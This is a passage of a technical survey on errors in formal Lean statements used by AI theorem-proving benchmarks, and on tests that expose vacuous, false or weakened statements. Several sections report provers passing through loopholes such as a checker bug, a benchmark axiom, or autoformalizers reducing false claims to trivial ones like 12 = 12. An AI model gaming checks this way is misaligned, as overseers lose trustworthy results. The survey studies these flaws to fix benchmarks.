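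The changes could only go one way, because the reviewers looked only at translations that already had a positive label. They examined 88 of the 102 because their own tool had not accepted them. The review shows that experts will withdraw approval when someone points to a specific discrepancy, but not how many rejected translations they would have accepted on a second reading.

### A ceiling for provers

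Because 104 of the 367 statements are false, no prover can prove more than 263 of them, or 71.7%. A developer who saw a score of 65% might think the prover could still improve a lot, when it had already proved about nine tenths of the statements that could be proved.

The ceiling also narrows the gap between provers' scores. If one prover can prove 90% of the statements that are not false and another can prove 70%, they score 64.5% and 50.2% on the whole benchmark. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 14.

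Weakened statements raise a prover's score. If all 100 unfaithful statements that are not false can be proved, a perfect prover would earn 100 of its 263 points, or 38%, for proving theorems that differ from the exercises.

In the discussion of Poiroux's post, Jason Rute suggested that the benchmark should have asked provers to prove or disprove each statement. This would remove the ceiling on scores, because a prover could earn the point for Exercise 6.16 by finding the counterexample. But the prover would earn that point for spotting a translator's mistake, so the score would be an even worse measure of whether it can do Axler's exercises. The change also would not fix weakened statements.

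### Smaller differences between autoformalizers

Any unfaithful reference can be a problem for an autoformalizer, even a true one. Researchers often test autoformalizers by checking whether a translation is equivalent to the reference, as StepFun-Formalizer's reward does, so a translation can pass by making the same mistake as the reference. An and colleagues call this coincidental agreement.

Let u be the share of references that are unfaithful, a the share of exercises that a model translates faithfully, and c the share of the unfaithful references that it happens to match. If the model is equally good on all exercises and the program recognizes exactly the equivalent pairs, the measured score is

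> (1 − u) · a + u · c.

With the audit's figure of 204 in 367, u is 55.6%. A perfect translator has a = 100% and c = 0, so it would score 44.4%. Three invented models show what happens below that level:

| Model | Faithful translations (a) | Wrong references matched (c) | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 38.3% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 33.3% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 38.9% |

In this example, model A is 30 points better than model B but scores only 5 points higher on the benchmark. Model C is no better than B but scores higher than A because it more often makes the same mistakes as ProofNet's annotators. Poiroux had warned in his post that faulty references could favour models whose errors resemble human ones. The real distortion is probably smaller, since a program may be able to prove that a faithful translation and a harmlessly different reference are equivalent.

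Memorization could produce the same kind of agreement. Alex Meiburg reported in the forum discussion that ChatGPT, given the first half of a ProofNet exercise in English, had completed the text almost correctly. Poiroux answered that the exercises come from well-known textbooks, and that the real concern would be a model that had memorized the formal statements. Such a model would reproduce their errors and get credit for them. Poiroux and colleagues later looked for signs of this memorization in the models they tested and judged it unlikely.

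Reference errors mattered less when ProofNet was new. The best method in the original paper translated only 16.1% of the exercises correctly, and a human expert judged the results without relying on the references. By 2025, models were about as accurate as the human annotators. Chen and colleagues had people check their 8-billion-parameter autoformalizer's output on ProofNet's test half, and 69.4% of its statements were correct. The same team found that 61.5% of the benchmark's human-written statements were correct. The two figures cover different sets of exercises, so they do not prove that the model translates better than the annotators did. But when the model's translation disagrees with the reference, there is no longer much reason to assume that the reference is right.

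## Errors exposed by provers in PutnamBench and in open problems

When Poiroux's team repaired ProofNet, they read a prover's proofs to see whether any exploited a faulty statement. Provers were still weak then. As provers have improved, their proofs and disproofs have revealed mistakes that careful readers had missed in the formal statements of competition problems and open conjectures.

### How a proof reveals a wrong statement

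A mathematician who knows a problem tends to read the intended meaning into the Lean code, but a prover works only from the code, so its proof may use any shortcut the code allows.

The clearest sign of a misformalized statement is a disproof. Competition problems and textbook exercises are nearly always true, so a disproof of the formal version means that the translation or, occasionally, the source is wrong. The counterexample often shows where the error is. A disproof of an open conjecture may instead show that the conjecture itself is false. The Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps, turned out to be false in 2026, and a formal disproof of the version already in *Formal Conjectures* confirmed it.

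A proof that derives a contradiction from the hypotheses shows that the statement is vacuous. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved one of miniF2F's algebra problems this way. Its developers and the Kimina-Prover team had both overlooked the error, and Kimina-Prover's failure to prove the problem had not revealed it.

A surprisingly short proof is weaker evidence of a misformalized statement. The problem may be easy, Mathlib may already contain the main step, or the checking software may have a bug. In 2025 some published proofs of Putnam problems relied on such a bug, and Rute (2025) asked that the benchmark's lead author verify solutions before adding them to its leaderboard. A person has to read the proof to work out which explanation is right.

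Erdős Problem 918, about infinite graphs, shows how this works. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours with which one can colour its vertices so that neighbours always differ. The three smallest infinite sizes are ℵ₀ (the size of the set of natural numbers), ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. An internal draft for *Formal Conjectures* asked whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which any ℵ₁ vertices, with all the edges between them, form a graph of chromatic number exactly ℵ₀. AlphaProof found a trivial solution. One can rule out such a graph like this:

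1. Take any ℵ₁ of the vertices. By assumption, ℵ₀ colours are enough for them.
2. There are so many more vertices than colours that some colour must appear on ℵ₁ of them.
3. Vertices of the same colour have no edges between them, so this smaller graph needs only one colour. Its chromatic number is 1 instead of ℵ₀.

This argument has nothing to do with what makes the problem interesting. The maintainers traced the fault to a 1969 paper by Erdős, which lacks the phrase "at most ℵ₀" found in a 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal. They changed = to ≤ in the Lean code, and the argument no longer works.

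The method's main weakness is that it misses weakened statements that are still hard. If a translator drops half of a difficult conclusion, the prover may return a long, substantial proof of the other half, and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement. As with ProofNet, the method also misses false statements that the prover cannot disprove. Some developers now routinely filter statements by trying to disprove them automatically, which has the same limits.

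### PutnamBench

The Putnam competition is a yearly exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PUTNAMBENCH*, formalized 640 of its problems in Lean and Isabelle, and 417 of them in Coq (now called Rocq). Students experienced with proof assistants spent about 25 minutes formalizing each statement, and a second person then spent about 10 minutes checking it.

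Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. miniF2F writes the answer into the theorem, but PutnamBench keeps it in a separate definition, so a tester can supply it or leave it blank for the prover. If it is left blank, a prover could fill it in by repeating the question, as in miniF2F-v2c. Tsoukalas and colleagues supplied the answer in their own tests.

George Tsoukalas announced the benchmark on the Lean forum in July 2024, in *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, 2024), and warned that it was "likely imperfect". Twenty-three minutes later, David Renshaw questioned Problem B5 from 2008, which the paper prints as its example of a separate answer. The problem is to find all continuously differentiable functions f such that, for every rational number q, f(q) is rational and has the same denominator as q. In outline, the Lean version was:

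```
theorem putnam_2008_b5
  (fqsat : (ℝ → ℝ) → ℚ → Prop := ...)
  (fsat : (ℝ → ℝ) → Prop := fun f => ∀ q : ℚ, fqsat f q)
  : ∀ f : (ℝ → ℝ), fsat f ↔ f ∈ solution
```

The translators meant `fsat` to stand for the property in the problem. But in this position, `:=` only gives a default value, which anyone who applies the theorem can replace. The theorem therefore has to hold for every property `fsat`, including one that no function has. It fails for that property because the solution set is not empty (it contains f(x) = x, for example). Adam Topaz found the same mistake in a 1988 problem ten minutes after Renshaw's post.

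Eric Wieser reported two more faults in the following weeks. By default, Lean may treat an undeclared name as a new variable and put "for every" in front of it, which had given a handful of the statements meaningless variables. In another problem, the translators had defined the area of a triangle in three-dimensional space as its volume, which is always 0. Joseph Myers concluded that it is hard to trust a formal statement until somebody has formalized a solution.

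Provers could not have found these errors at the time. The methods that Tsoukalas and colleagues tested in Lean solved only one of the 640 problems, and by March 2025 the best leaderboard entry had solved 8 of 657. The early corrections therefore came from readers. In August 2024 Tsoukalas merged a batch of ten from one contributor, who expected to be able to fix many more.

Three later repairs show how differently small mistakes can affect a prover:

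- **1980, Problem A4.** The problem concerns integers a, b and c that are not all zero and are each less than a million in absolute value. Contestants had to show that |a + b√2 + c√3| can be less than 10⁻¹¹ but is always more than 10⁻²¹. The formal version had lost a "not" and required a, b and c all to be zero. That condition makes the first part trivial and the second part false.
- **1989, Problem B6.** The problem involves a sum of values of a function f at points x₁, x₂, … between 0 and 1. The translator had written f(i + 1) instead of f(xᵢ₊₁), so the Lean version evaluated f at 1, 2, 3 and so on. It compiled because Lean silently converts the whole number i + 1 to a real number.
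- **1997, Problem A5.** The task is to decide whether the number of ordered lists of ten positive integers whose reciprocals add up to 1 is odd or even. The formal version counted only lists in nondecreasing order. The usual solution pairs up lists by swapping two unequal entries, which is impossible if every list must stay sorted.

A strong prover could expose the 1980 error with a short disproof. The 1997 error is harder to detect because the altered question is probably much harder than the original, so a prover might fail on it.

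The best first-hand count of errors found by a prover comes from Logical Intelligence, an AI company. Its system Aleph, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, proved 668 of the 672 problems that PutnamBench then had in Lean. In the process, it disproved 15 of the formal statements, suggested corrections and proved the corrected versions. The company reports that the PutnamBench team verified this.

Fifteen is about 2% of the benchmark, but only a lower bound on the number of misformalizations, because if Aleph had proved a weakened statement, it would have appeared in the announcement as a solved problem.

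#### Comparing entries on the leaderboard

With those 15 false statements in the benchmark, no prover could have solved more than 657 of the 672 problems, or 97.8%. Aleph scored 668 (99.4%) with the repairs and would have scored 653 (97.2%) without them. Two points hardly matter when comparing provers that solve 1% and 20% of the problems, but they can determine the order of the top entries.

Repairs to false statements put earlier entries at a disadvantage, because those provers could not have proved the original versions. Repairs to weakened statements favor earlier entries, which keep credit for the easier theorem until someone reruns the prover. The number of Lean problems has also grown from 640 to 657 and then 672, so the same percentage can represent different numbers of solved problems. A fair comparison would rerun the older provers or use only the problems whose statements have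 not changed.

### Erdős Problem 124

Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's open problems. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave one of them, Problem 124, to Harmonic's prover Aristotle, using a formal statement from *Formal Conjectures*. Aristotle found a proof within hours.

The problem starts with different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, such that 1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) is at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 are an example, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these numbers that uses no power of the same dᵢ twice. The answer is yes, and the proof is short:

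1. List the powers 1, d, d², … of all the dᵢ together in increasing order. (The number 1 appears once for each dᵢ.)
2. Let x be any power in the list. By the formula for a geometric series, the powers of a single dᵢ that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(dᵢ − 1).
3. Add these totals for all the dᵢ. Since the fractions 1/(dᵢ − 1) add up to at least 1, all the entries smaller than x add up to at least x − 1.
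4. So no entry exceeds the sum of the smaller ones by more than 1. By a known result called Brown's criterion, every positive integer is then a sum of different entries in the list.

A problem open for almost 30 years was suddenly at the level of a competition exercise. Kevin Buzzard first responded on the Lean forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), that somebody who knew the problem should check the formal statement.

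According to the *Formal Conjectures* paper, the Lean statement initially contained an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof did not use this hypothesis, so it also proves the theorem without it. Alexeev considered the result a faithful formalization of a strengthened version of the conjecture on Bloom's website.

The problem was easy because of its source. Bloom explained in the same discussion that Erdős had asked two versions. The harder one is in a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with Burr, Graham and Li, and the easier one is in two problem collections he published alone in 1997. Aristotle solved the easier version. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, without which the problem follows from Brown's criterion.

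Google DeepMind's current Lean page, *Erdős Problem 124*, has separate theorems for the two versions. The solved version allows all powers, starting with d⁰ = 1, while the other allows only those from dᵏ upward, for any k above 0. Without 1, the smallest allowed power is at least 3, and the short proof fails at the first step.

Nobody knows whether Erdős misstated the problem in 1997. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have intended the harder version and written it down wrongly, but called this pure speculation. He also noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have meant what he wrote, and the Lean statement would then be faithful to a question that was easier than he thought.

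Comparing the Lean code with the 1997 text would not have revealed this, because they agree on this point. The problem number also doesn't identify which version somebody has solved. Logical Intelligence lists Problem 124 among Aleph's achievements without specifying the version.

Erdős Problem 728 also had a gap in its source. The problem is how far a + b can exceed n if a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. The original text required a, b > εn and a + b > n + C log n, for given positive constants ε and C. If ε < 1, a = b = n is a solution for any large n, because both products are then n!·n!. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* restricted ε to small values and added an upper limit of n + C′ log n on a + b, which excludes this solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents a proof for the difficult case, based on Aristotle's work in Lean.

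### Reviewing *Formal Conjectures*

*Formal Conjectures* has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures and 2,923 solved research problems. The rest are supporting statements, mostly tests of definitions. Other projects reuse the collection's statements. The research organization Epoch AI, for example, took 50 of the 68 statements in its benchmark of open conjectures from it. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, it used the collection's existing statement with only technical changes. Nobody could have adjusted a statement that other people wrote in advance to suit the proof, but everyone who reuses it inherits any mistake it contains.

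Someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics has to review each contribution. Reviewers also use language models to compare the Lean code with its source, and run AlphaProof on new submissions. Contributors add small test theorems for new definitions. One early definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including the infinitely many zero coefficients above its degree. No polynomial satisfies that, and a test such as "1 + x has odd coefficients" would have exposed the mistake.

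AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the whole collection. The maintainers report that they mostly find misformalizations when they inspect the results.

When a problem asks for an answer, the maintainers fix the answer's type in advance. Otherwise, somebody could complete `1 / 2 * 2 = ?` in Lean with either the natural number 0 or the rational number 1, because the answer's type determines which kind of division Lean uses.

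The paper sorts 291 repairs by cause:

| Cause of the error | Repairs |
|---|---|
| The translator misrepresented the text, for example by omitting a hypothesis | 140 |
| The translator overlooked how Lean treats a type or operation | 103 |
| The source left a convention unstated | 23 |
| The statement had changed as the literature repeated it | 15 |
| The translator misjudged Lean's syntax, for example by misplacing brackets | 9 |
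| The source contained a mathematical error | 1 |

Translators caused 252 of these errors, or 87%. The other 39 were already in the sources, so a reader who only compares the Lean code with the text is likely to miss them.

#### Why repairs per statement are not an error rate

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports 511 merged repairs and 3,604 statements in the collection as of 2 October 2026, or about 14 repairs per 100 statements. The project's own figures are 291 repairs and 7,559 statements, or fewer than 4 per 100. The two sources evidently count both repairs and statements differently.

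Neither ratio is the share of statements that are wrong. A single statement may need several repairs (the paper cites four separate code changes in connection with Erdős Problem 128), and each successful repair removes an error from the collection. The count also omits errors that nobody has found. Both ratios rise when people search harder for errors. If the maintainers stopped running provers and reading statements, the number of repairs would stop growing without the statements becoming more accurate.

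To estimate the error rate, the maintainers audited a frozen test set of 100 statements, drawn at random from everything except the open conjectures. They found at least 14 unfaithful, which matches Browning and colleagues' ratio only by coincidence. Seven of the 14 were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak.

These errors have a limited effect on scores. The four unprovable statements cap the score at 96%, but the best result in the paper is 68%, by Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean. At most two of the weak statements had a trivial shortcut. The maintainers never correct a frozen set but put repairs into the next version, so results on the same version stay comparable. PutnamBench's maintainers correct problems in place, so results from before and after a correction are not comparable.

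The audit also tests how well a prover exposes errors. AlphaProof attempted all 100 statements in ten separate runs, with up to 16,000 search steps per attempt, and disproved none of them, so it missed all four unprovable statements. The maintainers identified those four from earlier repairs and from checks by people and language models.

The sample included none of the 1,642 open conjectures, so the rate may be different for them. Errors there are harder to find because there is no known proof to compare with the formal statement.

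## Logical tests for vacuous and false statements

Provers often expose a wrong statement by accident while trying to solve it, but developers can also search for wrong statements before they train or test a prover. Several logical tests need only the formal statement, not the informal problem, so a program can run them on millions of statements.

A statement of the form "for every x, if H(x), then C(x)" cannot be both vacuous and false, because a counterexample has to satisfy H. The two faults therefore need separate tests.

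### Deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses

The usual test for vacuity replaces the conclusion with `False` and asks a prover to prove the result. Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, used this test to clean a synthetic training set, under the name "hypothesis rejection". One of their machine-written statements assumed:

```
(h₀ : ∀ z : ℂ, z^2 = -1 ∧ z^3 = -1 ∧ z^6 = 1)
```

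The prover substituted z = 1, which turns the first equation into 1 = −1. (Changing "every z" to "some z" would not have helped, because z² = −1 and z³ = −1 together imply z = 1.) The developers started with 869,659 informal problems and had 712,073 formal statements left after this test and a separate quality filter. Poiroux and colleagues later used a similar search when they repaired ProofNet.

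A proof of `False` shows for certain that nothing satisfies the hypotheses. It doesn't always show that the translation is wrong. One can state the irrationality of √2 like this:

```
theorem sqrt_two (a b : ℕ) (hb : b > 0) (h : a^2 = 2 * b^2) : False
```

This statement is faithful, and its hypotheses contradict each other because the theorem states that they do. A filter that discards every statement with contradictory hypotheses would discard this one once the prover could prove the theorem.

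If the prover fails to derive `False`, the hypotheses may be consistent, or the contradiction may be too hard to find. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a hard case from the formalization of a reference work on special functions. One theorem assumed both that a list of the zeros of the Fresnel integrals was complete and that it was in a certain order. These assumptions were incompatible, but nobody noticed until someone reviewed the proof.

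The two researchers therefore added a check to run after a prover succeeds. They replace the conclusion with `VacQ`, a proposition about which Lean has no information, and compile the same proof again. If it still compiles, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because it derived a contradiction instead. The check requires no new proof search, but it tests only that one proof, so a vacuous theorem would pass if the prover happened to prove it by the intended argument.

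### Proving the negation

To test for falsity, a prover tries to prove that some x satisfies H but not C. If it succeeds, the formal statement is false. *Maestro* (2026) reports 22 such disproofs across five benchmarks, all in Lean code that compiles. One concerns a 2017 Putnam problem about a power series f whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. Contestants had to show that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. The translator wrote the conclusion as `Irrational (f 1/2)`, which Lean reads as f(1)/2. The statement is then false:

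1. Some choice of coefficients does give f(2/3) = 3/2.
2. Infinitely many of these coefficients are 1, because a finite sum of powers of 2/3 is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 3, and 3/2 is not.
3. At x = 1 the series therefore diverges, and Lean gives a divergent sum the value 0.
4. So f(1)/2 is 0, which is rational.

Most of the 22 errors came from the translation, but in one case the source paper was already wrong.

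The method also works for software. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) tests three provers on CLEVER and VERINA, two program verification benchmarks. Aristotle's search for negations and Claude Code's comments on its own attempts exposed 17 wrong entries in CLEVER and 6 in VERINA. Claude Code then repaired all 23, and the best prover proved 20 of the repaired statements.

Developers need to be careful about what they negate. Xin and colleagues found that at least 20% of their statements were still incorrect after filtering, so they searched for a proof and a disproof in parallel and stopped when either search succeeded. They kept the disproofs as extra training data. But in the paper, the goal for the disproof has the same hypotheses and negates only the conclusion ("for every x, if H(x), then not C(x)"), which is a much stronger claim than the negation of the whole statement.

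The version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros is false, but it cannot be disproved in the paper's form. A prover would have to show that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for all natural numbers whenever n is at least 3, which is also false, so the searches for a proof and a disproof would both fail. Proving the negation of the whole statement takes only one counterexample, such as a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. For a vacuous statement, both of the paper's goals have proofs, so a proof of the second goal is not enough to call a statement false.

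Failing to disprove a statement does not settle whether it is true. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a project in which one AI agent had to assume that each proposed statement was false or vacuous and try to show it. The paper warns that failure to find a counterexample is not evidence of truth. That is slightly too strong, since failure is some evidence if the prover usually finds counterexamples when they exist. However, AlphaProof disproved none of the four unprovable statements in the *Formal Conjectures* test set.

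Repeated failure to prove a statement can be a sign that it is false. *AI4SLT* (2026), a paper on a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false goals that an AI agent missed in several rounds of reviewing its own work. The agent kept leaving the proofs unfinished and proposing increasingly drastic changes to their structure until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking the statement whenever a proof stays unfinished for long.

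### Trying small values

Trying concrete values can disprove a statement with less computation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use integers from −10 to 10 and small lists. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing tool that tests statements with random values. When a reviewer deleted the hypothesis m ≤ n from a theorem that n − m + m = n for natural numbers, the tool took 0.4 seconds to propose n = 0 and m = 1, which make the left side 1 and the right side 0. Once the kernel confirms the calculation, such a counterexample is as conclusive as any other disproof.

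A search that finds no counterexample may never have tried a value that satisfies the hypotheses. miniF2F's false statement about cube roots has a hypothesis that only four real numbers satisfy, all of them irrational. A program could try integers or random decimals for years without testing any of the four.

Mei and Douglas face a related difficulty when they test formulas about special functions by calculating both sides to high precision at sample points. The test catches a wrong sign or index, but it will probably miss an error if the formula fails only at isolated points. It also misses a domain that the translator made too small, because every sample point comes from that smaller domain.

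### Finding an example that satisfies the hypotheses

One can rule out vacuity by giving an example that satisfies all the hypotheses. For the faithful version of Fermat's Last Theorem, a = b = c = 1 and n = 3 satisfy them.

Finding an example that satisfies a theorem's hypotheses can take some thought. FormalMATH's problem about divisors assumes a sequence whose terms a_d, summed over the divisors d of n, give 2ⁿ. After a repair that excludes n = 0, a maintainer would have to find such a sequence and prove in Lean that it has this property for every n. One example is 2, 2, 6, 12, …, where a_n counts the binary strings of length n that are not repetitions of a shorter string. (For n = 4, the sum is 2 + 2 + 12 = 16.) This work may be why automatic filters usually try to derive `False` from the hypotheses instead.

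An example that satisfies the hypotheses proves that the statement isn't vacuous, but the example may be trivial. A theorem about groups would pass this test even if only the one-element group satisfied its hypotheses. Failing to find an example doesn't prove that the formalization is wrong. The theorem that √2 is irrational has none, and mathematicians often prove things about objects that may not exist, such as the smallest counterexample to an open conjecture.

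### Letting basic automation try

Lean has simple tactics for routine goals, such as `rfl`, which checks whether two sides are equal by definition, and `simp`, which simplifies expressions. If one of them immediately proves an olympiad problem, the formal statement is probably wrong. However, these tactics can also prove correct statements of easy problems, such as 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

*Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists patterns that produce vacuous statements. Some theorems conclude `True`, and others claim that there is an x with x = x. A vacuous theorem is harder to spot when a definition it uses sets the central concept to `True`, because the theorem itself looks normal.

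A statement that automation fails to prove may still be much too weak, because its proof may need only a few more steps than the tactic can take.

### Checkers for missing guards

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a set of programs that inspect Lean statements for common faults. Many of these programs look for a missing *guard*, a condition that keeps an operation within its ordinary mathematical meaning. For each statement, such a checker works through four steps:

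1. It finds the risky operations, such as division, subtraction of natural numbers, square roots and logarithms.
2. It writes down the guard that each one needs. For a / b this is b ≠ 0, and for a − b in the natural numbers it is b ≤ a.
3. It tries to prove the guard from the hypotheses with three simple tactics. From 0 < b, for example, they can derive b ≠ 0.
4. If they all fail, it reports a finding.

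A report of a missing guard is only a warning. The tactics prove about 60% of the guards that are present, and the rest cause false alarms. Even when a guard is missing, the statement may still be true and faithful. Other checkers look for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and axioms, and can produce a machine-checked certificate that something is wrong.

The researchers ran the checkers on 13 variants of five benchmarks. The table shows eight of the variants and the total for all 13.

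| Variant | Statements | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, uncorrected | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet# | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, Yang's version | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F-v2s | 488 | 181 | 8 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| All 13 variants | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

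The totals count many problems more than once. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, and two of these contain the same Harmonic statements, so 74 findings appear twice. FormalMATH appears both in full and as a selection of 425 problems. The paper warns against reading the counts as error rates.

Half of the 398 certified findings are axioms, and all 199 of these are in ProverBench. An axiom is a claim that Lean accepts without proof, and the paper prints this one as an example of an "unsound" axiom (with R for the real numbers):

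```
axiom sol_prop {a : R} (ha : -1 < a) : -1 < -a / (1 + a)
```

The claim is true, because −a/(1 + a) equals 1/(1 + a) − 1 and 1/(1 + a) is positive. But a prover can cite the axiom instead of proving the claim, which is a serious fault in a benchmark. This fault is a loophole in proof acceptance and doesn't show that any statement is false or vacuous. Excluding the axioms leaves 199 certified findings, of which 79 are counterexamples.

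The number of warnings is also a poor guide to quality. Auditors corrected miniF2F-v2s by hand, but it has more warnings than Yang's version. One reason may be that the auditors deleted some assumptions that denominators were not zero. v2s has 45 warnings about division, and Yang's version has 34.

A dataset with few certified faults may still contain many false statements. In the uncorrected ProofNet, the checkers certified five statements as wrong, all by counterexample. An and colleagues later judged 104 of its statements false. Even if all five are among the 104, the checkers found only about one in twenty. Such a low rate is expected because the checkers mostly try integers and short lists.

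### Testing an autoformalizer with false steps

A prover can also test the autoformalizer itself. If a step in a mathematical argument is wrong, a faithful translation of it is wrong too, and nobody should be able to prove it. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, built a benchmark on this idea:

1. They took 1,179 solutions that people had checked and split them into 12,784 steps.
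2. They had GPT-5.2 alter each step so that it became false but still looked plausible.
3. An autoformalizer translated both the correct and the false version of each step.
4. A prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tried to prove each translation and its negation. Here the negation was that of the whole statement.

If the prover refutes the translation of a correct step, the autoformalizer has introduced an error. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the paper calls this *silent correction*. An autoformalizer also fails if its output doesn't compile. Let E be the share of correct steps whose translations the prover refutes, C the share of false steps whose translations it proves, and F the share of all inputs without a valid translation. The share of unfaithful translations is then at least

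> ½E + ½C + F.

For example, suppose there are 100 correct steps and a false version of each. The prover refutes 5 translations of correct steps and proves 30 translations of false ones, and 10 translations of each kind don't compile. That makes 55 failures in 200 translations, or 27.5%.

The figure is a lower bound because each counted failure is evidence of an unfaithful translation, but the count misses many other unfaithful translations. A weak prover fails to detect some of them, which can only lower the figure. An autoformalizer could even score a perfect 0 by translating every correct step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1.

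The logic also requires that the altered steps are false. Three language models judged an average of 97.8% of them false, and people who checked a sample of 219 agreed with one of these models in 95.9% of cases. Leaving out the doubtful steps changed no result by more than 0.01.

Of the eight systems tested, all four specialized autoformalizers often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel's autoformalizer was the best of the four at translating correct steps, but it also had the highest rate of this silent correction on the three hardest of the four datasets. The four general-purpose models silently corrected false steps less often. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower overall failure rates than Goedel's model on every dataset.

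Part of that difference may come from the prompt for the general-purpose models, which told them not to correct mistakes and gave two examples of false steps translated without correction. The paper doesn't mention a similar prompt for the specialized models.

Only some of the failures called "silent correction" really correct the mistake, as when StepFun-Formalizer changed the 118 in 2 × 54 = 118 back to 108. Another false step claimed that 3^(x+2) = 51 if 3^x = 5 (the right answer is 45). Kimina-Autoformalizer kept the wrong number but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement is vacuous and the prover could prove it. GPT-5.2 reduced a false claim that a line segment was 12 units long to the statement 12 = 12. Claude Opus 4.7 once added a false equation as a hypothesis.

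A real correction can be welcome in training data, but it does harm when someone uses Lean to check an argument, because it removes the error before Lean can detect it.

### Why weakened statements pass

Fermat's Last Theorem restricted to exponent 4 passes all of these tests. Its hypotheses hold for a = b = c = 1, so no prover can derive a contradiction from them. The theorem is true, so it has no disproof and no counterexample. Basic automation will also fail to prove it unless it finds the proof in Mathlib.

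No test that receives only the formal statement can reliably detect this error. The statement is a faithful translation of the exercise "prove Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 4" but not of "prove Fermat's Last Theorem". The test has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

Che and colleagues ran their tool on 1,527 statements already labeled for faithfulness, most of them machine translations of ProofNet exercises. It flagged 47 statements because of a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses, and 45 of these were labeled unfaithful. The other two were translations of an exercise that fails for n = 0, so their labels may have been wrong. A flag is therefore very reliable, but the 45 were only about 5% of the unfaithful statements. Also flagging statements with an unnecessary hypothesis raised the share caught to 8%, with more false alarms. Most of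 the remaining unfaithful statements were true and consistent but expressed a different claim from the original.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes an autoformalizer that, given a problem whose answer was 129, stated that some number greater than 125 equals 129. This is true, but it omits everything the problem said about the number. The paper estimates that only about 43% of the 314 statements that a prover had proved were faithful, although this estimate is based on 45 examples checked by one person.

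Checking the proof with more kernels makes no difference either, because they all check the same statement. On 4 December 2026, Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with a deliberately wrong version of Goldbach's conjecture. The intended claim is that every even number n from 6 upward is the sum of two odd primes p and q. Instead of p + q = n, the Lean version requires in effect that

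```
(p + q) - n = 0
```

In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the condition holds whenever p + q is at most n. The proof therefore uses p = q = 3 for every n, and all six kernel checks accepted it. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers and found that 3 + 3 equaled the number only for 6.

A checker for missing guards would probably have flagged the subtraction, since nothing in the statement ensures that n is at most p + q. But the translator could have written the same condition as p + q ≤ n. That version has no subtraction to flag, and only someone who knows that Goldbach's conjecture is about equality would see that it is wrong.

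## Back-translation and model judges

Logical tests miss weakened statements because they don't use the informal problem. A language model can read both the problem and the Lean code, so developers often ask one whether the two match. This *model judge* can in principle detect any kind of misformalization, but its answer can be wrong, whereas a counterexample or a proof of `False` is conclusive.

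### Translating the statement back

In one common procedure, the judge never sees the Lean code. The developers of Herald, an autoformalizer, checked its translations in four steps, and Ospanov and colleagues later repeated the procedure with a newer model in the last step:

1. Herald translates the problem into Lean.
2. Lean compiles the formal statement. If this fails, so does the attempt.
3. A second model translates the Lean code back into English. This step is the *back-translation*.
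4. A third model compares the back-translation with the original problem and decides whether they are equivalent.

The third model only has to compare two English texts, which takes no knowledge of Lean. Step 3 is risky because the back-translation may match the problem even though the Lean code does not. The deliberately wrong version of Goldbach's conjecture is an example. It requires `(p + q) - n = 0` instead of p + q = n, which is a weaker condition because Lean's subtraction stops at 0.

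A back-translator might write, "For every even number n ≥ 6 there are odd primes p and q such that p + q − n = 0." In ordinary mathematics this equation means p + q = n, so the sentence states Goldbach's conjecture, and even a careful judge would accept it.

This back-translation copies the formula symbol for symbol, which repairs the error because the minus sign means something different in Lean than in English. To preserve the error, the back-translator would have to know Lean's convention and write "p + q is at most n". A literal back-translation could also repair the error in ProofNet's definition of a perfect set, because it would keep the term "cluster point", which many textbooks use in the sense that makes the definition correct.

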